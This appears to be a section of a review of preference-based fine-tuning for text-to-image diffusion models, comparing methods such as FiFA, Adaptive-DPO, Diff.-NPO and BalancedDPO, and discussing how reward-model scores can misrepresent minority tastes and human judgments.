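Their last and least supported claim is that users will gradually adapt their taste to the model's, which they call "reversed alignment". They compare this to "value capture", philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for a simple number, such as a step count, replacing a richer value. The comparison fits developers better than users, who never see the reward score that developers work to raise. All the experiments test models, so there is no evidence yet about whether users' tastes change. Following the same users' prompts over several months would provide some.

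#### The case for popular taste

Most people who ask for a picture of a baker without specifying a style probably want an attractive image. Raters in several of the studies described earlier preferred images from models trained on preferences. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general taste by default, but they object to models that keep following it after a user asks for something else.

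The reward models were also built to find appealing images. HPD v2's instructions put appeal ahead of matching the prompt, so HPS v2.1 follows those instructions when it scores a prettier picture above one that fits the prompt better. Guo and colleagues agree that these models do what their makers claim. Developers make a mistake when they treat such a score as a measure of everything a user wants.

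The rewritten prompts are unusual too. A language model wrote them, often asking for several faults in one picture, and Guo and colleagues don't report how often real users ask for anything similar. Some failures must also come from the image models themselves, since even models without this extra training didn't always follow the prompts. But that can't explain why DanceFlux did so much worse than FLUX Dev, the model it started from. The failures also aren't limited to strange requests. The models that Jena and colleagues trained made cartoons when people asked for photographs.

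#### FLUX Krea's alternative

According to Guo and colleagues, the team behind FLUX Krea wrote in 2025 that popular aesthetic reward models have systematic biases, and that averaging people's values gives a compromise that pleases nobody. The team instead tuned its model to its own preferences, partly to avoid a recognisable "AI look".

FLUX Krea followed requests for unattractive pictures better than the other FLUX models. This doesn't show that one team's taste is a better target than an average, since users who dislike the Krea team's taste still get it by default. The model started from a rawer version of FLUX, and Guo and colleagues suggest that its lighter training may have helped. To tell whether the team's taste or the lighter training made the difference, someone would have to train the same raw version on averaged preferences for about as long.

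## Which changes to the labels or their use help?

Rebalanced labels can change who appears in a model's images, and itemised feedback can show whether an image's problem is a malformed hand or general dullness. Other proposals keep the choice between two images but change which pairs a model trains on, how much each pair counts, or who makes the choice. They differ most in whether they treat disagreement as noise to remove or information to keep.

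### Training on fewer, clearer pairs

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that Pick-a-Pic v2 is so large and noisy that it slows training down. Their method, FiFA, gives every pair an importance score and keeps only the highest-scoring pairs:

importance = |*r*(*c*, *w*) − *r*(*c*, *l*)| + α × (prompt quality) + γ × log(distance to similar prompts).

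The first term is the gap between PickScore's scores for the winner *w* and the loser *l*. For the second, GPT-3.5 rates the prompt from 0 to 10, giving lower ratings to garbled or harmful prompts. The third is larger for prompts with few close neighbours in the dataset. A cap of five pairs per prompt, raised if necessary, keeps popular prompts from dominating.

FiFA kept 5,000 of about 850,000 pairs, or 0.6%. Training SDXL on them took 18 GPU-hours, compared with 1,760 for the full dataset. People then compared the two models on 400 prompts, with three annotators per prompt. Overall, annotators preferred the FiFA model's image 54.8% of the time and the full-dataset model's 37.0%.

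Other researchers had trained and published the full-data model using different settings, so the selection of pairs may not explain the whole difference. The result shows that a small, well-chosen set can be enough, but not that the other 845,000 pairs do harm. Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a small set for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Random pairs did worse than FiFA's, and pairs with small gaps did worst. But they measured this with PickScore, which had also helped choose FiFA's pairs.

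Selecting pairs by the gap alone lowered the average prompt rating from 6.8 to 5.7, because the clearest pairs came disproportionately from bad prompts. Adding the prompt rating to the formula corrected this and seems to have made the model safer. The researchers generated images from three short prompts, such as "a woman standing", and labelled the harmful ones by hand. Harmful images were more common after training on the full dataset than in the original model, but less common after training on FiFA's pairs. Shorter training alone can't explain the decrease, since it would only have kept the model closer to the original.

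Like HPDv3's agreement filter, this filtering may remove minority tastes along with careless choices. Yang and colleagues say that the images in a small-gap pair usually differ only in style, and that another annotator might well choose the other image. Most pairs in Pick-a-Pic have small gaps.

For fine-tuning, though, dropping a contested pair can serve a minority better than training on it. In the earlier example of warm and cold portraits, training on the pooled votes with a weak penalty raised the warm portrait's share of the output from 50% to 96%. If the filter removes that pair, the share stays near 50%, so people who like cold light still get it about half the time, although the model doesn't learn which users prefer it.

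### Giving unusual labels less weight

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, divide the troublesome labels in Pick-a-Pic into mistakes and sincere choices that most people wouldn't make. To illustrate the second kind, they showed 25 people two images for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred one image and seven preferred the other, which is the one labeled as preferred in the dataset. The user who made that label had also written the prompt, so the chosen image presumably suited their purposes better.

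Their method, Adaptive-DPO, is "minority-aware" in the sense that it looks for such labels and reduces their influence. It has only the one label to go on for each pair, so it can't count votes. Instead, it compares the model in training with running averages of its earlier versions:

1. For each version, the software calculates the gap in implied reward between the labelled winner and loser.
2. It measures how strongly the versions disagree with the label (*c*) and how much the gap varies between versions (*s*).
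3. It multiplies the two to get *u* = *s* × *c*, and gives the pair a weight of 1 / (1 + *k* × *u*).

A *u* of 0.1 halves a pair's weight when *k* is 10, the value used for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A second adjustment requires a wider gap on pairs with a low *u*. Zhang and colleagues call their two measures "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but neither uses information about annotators.

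Adaptive-DPO is based on the idea that networks learn common patterns first, so a label that still conflicts with the model after some training is probably unusual. The user may have clicked on the wrong image or may like something most people don't. The method treats both cases the same way.

To test the method, the researchers reversed some of Pick-a-Pic's labels at random. The table gives the average ImageReward score after training Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored −0.15 beforehand.

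| Labels reversed | Diffusion-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

With 30% of the labels reversed, Adaptive-DPO still scored higher than Diffusion-DPO did with none reversed. By this measure, it evidently copes well with random mistakes. Minority tastes, however, are consistent. If 40% of people like cold light, their labels share a pattern that a model could learn. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently from the reversed labels in their experiment.

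Adaptive-DPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO was also much smaller on SDXL with the original labels, where they scored 0.95 and 0.87 respectively. Robust-DPO, an existing method for noisy labels that needs an estimate of the error rate, scored 0.93.

Adaptive-DPO makes sense for a developer who wants one model that suits popular taste and suspects that many labels are mistakes. It doesn't help people whose taste differs from the majority's, and probably leaves them worse off.

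### Keeping the split

A dataset can record disagreement only if several people judge each pair, as in MHP, most of HPDv3 and the HPD v2 test set.

One simple way to use these answers is to train on the share of votes instead of a single winner. If *d* is the score gap between the two cat-girl images, the loss for 18 votes against 7 is

−(18/25) log σ(*d*) − (7/25) log σ(−*d*),

which is lowest at *d* = log(18/7), or about 0.94. The model then predicts that 72% of people will prefer the first image.

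This makes the model less confident than a single label would, but still pools everyone's votes. To learn whose tastes differ, the model also needs data on who cast each vote.

### Learning one person's taste

A personalised reward model takes the user as an input, so *r*(*c*, *x*) becomes *r*(user, *c*, *x*). The same image can get different scores for two people, and both scores can be correct. Pick-a-Pic is a natural source of training data because it links each choice to a user. The training set of its first version averages about 133 choices per user.

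Whether 133 choices are enough depends on how much the model can learn from other people's choices. The LAION predictor has 769 parameters, too many to fit reliably from one person's 133 choices. If tastes fall into a few known groups, the model needs much less data. In the portrait example, where people choose their favourite light nine times out of ten, a new user's choice of the cold portrait raises the probability that she belongs to the cold-light group from 40% to 86%, and a second such choice raises it to 98%.

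Real choices are less informative, because two images rarely differ only in their light. If one pair in ten reveals something about a user's taste in light, it takes about twenty clicks to get two useful choices. The same user may also want cold light for a crime novel and warm light for a bakery, so the model has to learn how taste depends on the prompt. It therefore makes sense to learn most of the score from everyone's choices and only a small adjustment from each user's own. New users would start with the average taste.

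Personalised models are fairly easy to test without new raters. A developer can hold back some of each user's choices from training and check whether the personalised model predicts them better than PickScore does. A score based on average ratings, such as the LAION predictor's, is less suitable, because images that are exactly what a lover of abstract painting wants could still score lower.

### A game instead of a score

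Hu and colleagues' Nash-equilibrium method, published in May 2026, also drops the assumption that a single score explains everyone's choices, but it doesn't model individual users. It treats training as a game between two image models, which a model wins when people prefer its images to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing its output.

In the earlier cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with two thirds of the votes each time, all three images get the same Bradley–Terry score, so training on scores leaves the original mix unchanged. Suppose the original model makes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. A rival that always made C would win about 62% of comparisons against it. If the model made all three equally often, no rival could win more than half the comparisons, so this equal mix is the equilibrium. With a penalty for moving away from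 the original model, the solution lies between the two mixes.

The method, Diff.-NPO, approaches the equilibrium in rounds. The target for each new version of the model is

*p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) ∝ *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)<sup>γ</sup> × *p*<sub>prev</sub>(*x*)<sup>1−γ</sup> × e<sup>*P*(*x* beats *p*<sub>prev</sub>)/η</sup>,

where *p*<sub>ref</sub> is the original model, *p*<sub>prev</sub> is the previous version, and η limits the size of each step. At γ = 1 only the original model holds the new one back, as in DPO. At γ = 0 only the previous version does, and the model can gradually drift a long way. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, γ = ½ gave the best results on three of five scorers.

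In the experiments, the model made eight images for each prompt, and five scorers ranked them: PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. The image with the best average rank became the winner and the one with the worst became the loser. Average ranks put the eight images in a single order, so no cycle can appear, and the experiments don't test the argument about cycles. They do test training against a previous version. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the scorers rated Diff.-NPO's images higher than the original SDXL's 77.7% of the time on average, compared with 74.2% for DPO trained on freshly generated images.

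The game doesn't preserve minority preferences either. The warm portrait gets 58% of the pooled votes, so without a penalty the unbeatable model makes only warm portraits.

### Several scorers at once

Training on one scorer can damage qualities that it doesn't measure. Combining several scorers isn't straightforward, because their scales differ. PickScore's values are often around 21 and the aesthetic predictor's around 5. If the scores are simply added, the scorer whose scores vary most has the most influence.

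Voting avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues tried it as a simpler alternative to their own method. PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor each got one vote, as did the user who wrote the prompt, so three scorers could outvote the user. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the user's vote. HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor vote on each pair from Pick-a-Pic, and Diffusion-DPO trains on the majority's choice. Its code also replaces the frozen reference model with the current one every 100 steps.

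The table shows how often each scorer preferred the trained model to the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, in per cent.

| Source of the labels | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS only | 90 | 49 | 57 | 14 |
| CLIP only | 11 | 58 | 59 | 63 |
| PickScore only | 80 | 58 | 44 | 48 |
| Aesthetic predictor only | 52 | 27 | 56 | 58 |
| Sum of rescaled scores | 84 | 43 | 60 | 62 |
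| Majority vote | 85 | 78 | 64 | 69 |

The first row illustrates the problem, since training on HPS alone severely lowered the aesthetic score. Training on the majority vote caused no comparable drop in any score here. On SDXL, however, the aesthetic predictor scored the new model above the original only 44% of the time on Pick-a-Pic prompts, which was still better than Diffusion-DPO's 21%.

Strangely, the model trained on PickScore's labels usually scored lower than the original on PickScore itself, and training on the majority vote raised the CLIP result far more than training on CLIP's own labels did. Something besides the choice of labels, perhaps short or unstable training, must have affected the results, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

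Votes also don't record how much better an image is. If HPS, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor each score the image of the baker with two loaves slightly higher, it wins three to one, however much lower its CLIP score is. Four votes can also tie. Tamboli and colleagues' formula would then produce a label of zero, which provides no training signal, but they describe the second image as the winner.

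The four votes are not independent, because three of the models are built on CLIP and the fourth is CLIP itself. HPS and PickScore have also both learned to give attractive faces higher scores, which biases two of the four votes towards images that contain them.

### Changing the prompt instead of the image

Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues (2025) avoid image pairs entirely in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*. For each captioned image, a language model writes a similar caption that no longer fits, changing the objects or their number, materials and styles, positions, or the wider setting. Training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss with two captions in place of two images. The model learns to predict the noise added to the image better with the right caption than with the wrong one, relative to a frozen copy of itself.

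For a correct picture of the baker, the captions might say "three loaves" and "five loaves". The picture is the same in both cases, so a model can learn only how the words relate to it. This method is the opposite of training on an aesthetic score without a prompt. It can teach faithfulness, but the contrast between captions can't teach which images people find beautiful.

If the original caption is wrong, the label can be wrong too. Suppose a picture of two loaves has the caption "three loaves", and the language model changes "three" to "two". The new caption is correct, but the image model learns to prefer the original, wrong one. Training was also unstable at first, and the images deteriorated after several steps. Cheng Xian and colleagues fixed this by capping the part of the loss that comes from the altered captions.

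In their main experiment, they first fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the ordinary way on a million captioned images, apparently made with OpenAI's DALL·E 3. After this step, the new model's images scored higher on PickScore than the original model's for 69.1% of general test prompts. Adding the caption pairs raised this to 74.6%, so most of the improvement on PickScore came from the new training images. On CLIP, which is closer to what the method is meant to improve, adding the pairs raised the figure from 52.4% to 57.3%, a larger gain than the images alone had produced.

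A second experiment used the winning images from Pick-a-Pic. Users had chosen these images, although the researchers describe the result as comparable performance "without using any human annotation". The method still needs less data, because it doesn't use the losing images. The version based on DPO beat Diffusion-DPO on three of four scorers for Pick-a-Pic prompts. The version based on Diffusion-KTO did worse on HPS than the original Diffusion-KTO (71.4% versus 84.4%).

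### Who judged the results?

Reward models graded nearly all of these experiments, and in two cases the same reward models had also chosen the training labels.

| Method | Source of the labels | Judges in the main comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| FiFA | Users | PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic predictor; people for SDXL |
| Adaptive-DPO | Users | PickScore, HPS, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor |
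| Diff.-NPO | Five scorers | The same five scorers |
| BalancedDPO | Four scorers | The same four scorers |
| Altered captions | A language model | PickScore, HPS v2, ImageReward and CLIP |

High scores for Diff.-NPO and BalancedDPO show that the training worked as designed, but they are weak evidence that people would like the images more. If all the scorers overrate glossy pictures, a model that learns to make glossy pictures will get high scores from all of them.

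The problem is less direct for Adaptive-DPO, which trains on users' labels. But Adaptive-DPO gives less weight to labels that conflict with the rest of Pick-a-Pic, and PickScore learned to predict the typical choice in Pick-a-Pic. The reweighting would therefore tend to raise the model's PickScore even if it made the model worse for everyone with unusual taste. ImageReward is a somewhat more independent check because it learned from different raters, but it also reflects those raters' pooled taste.

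For the same reason, replacing people with machine judges doesn't remove human biases from the labels. HPS and PickScore were trained on the choices of earlier raters, so their scores reflect the instructions those raters were given and their preference for attractive faces. They also apply those raters' standards to much newer images. In 2026, PickScore still scores images based on the preferences of people who compared Stable Diffusion images in 2023. A general-purpose model may not have been trained on these datasets, but it isn't necessarily neutral. GPT-5-Chat, for example, did no better than PickScore in Guo and colleagues' test with deliberately unattractive pictures.

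These papers suggest that scores and human judgments can disagree in both directions. Zhang and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained only on winning images scored 0.31 on ImageReward, almost twice as high as Diffusion-DPO, yet they describe its images as low in quality. In FiFA's test on SDXL, the average PickScore was 23.17 with the filtered data and 23.10 with the full data, a seemingly negligible difference, but annotators preferred the model trained on the filtered data by almost 18 percentage points.

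Even FiFA's test with people pooled the annotators' answers, so it can't show whether the filter served some of them worse than others. In a better test, researchers could first learn each participant's taste, for example by having them choose between warm-lit and cold-lit portraits in several pairs, and then report satisfaction with the fine-tuned model separately for the people who prefer each kind of light.
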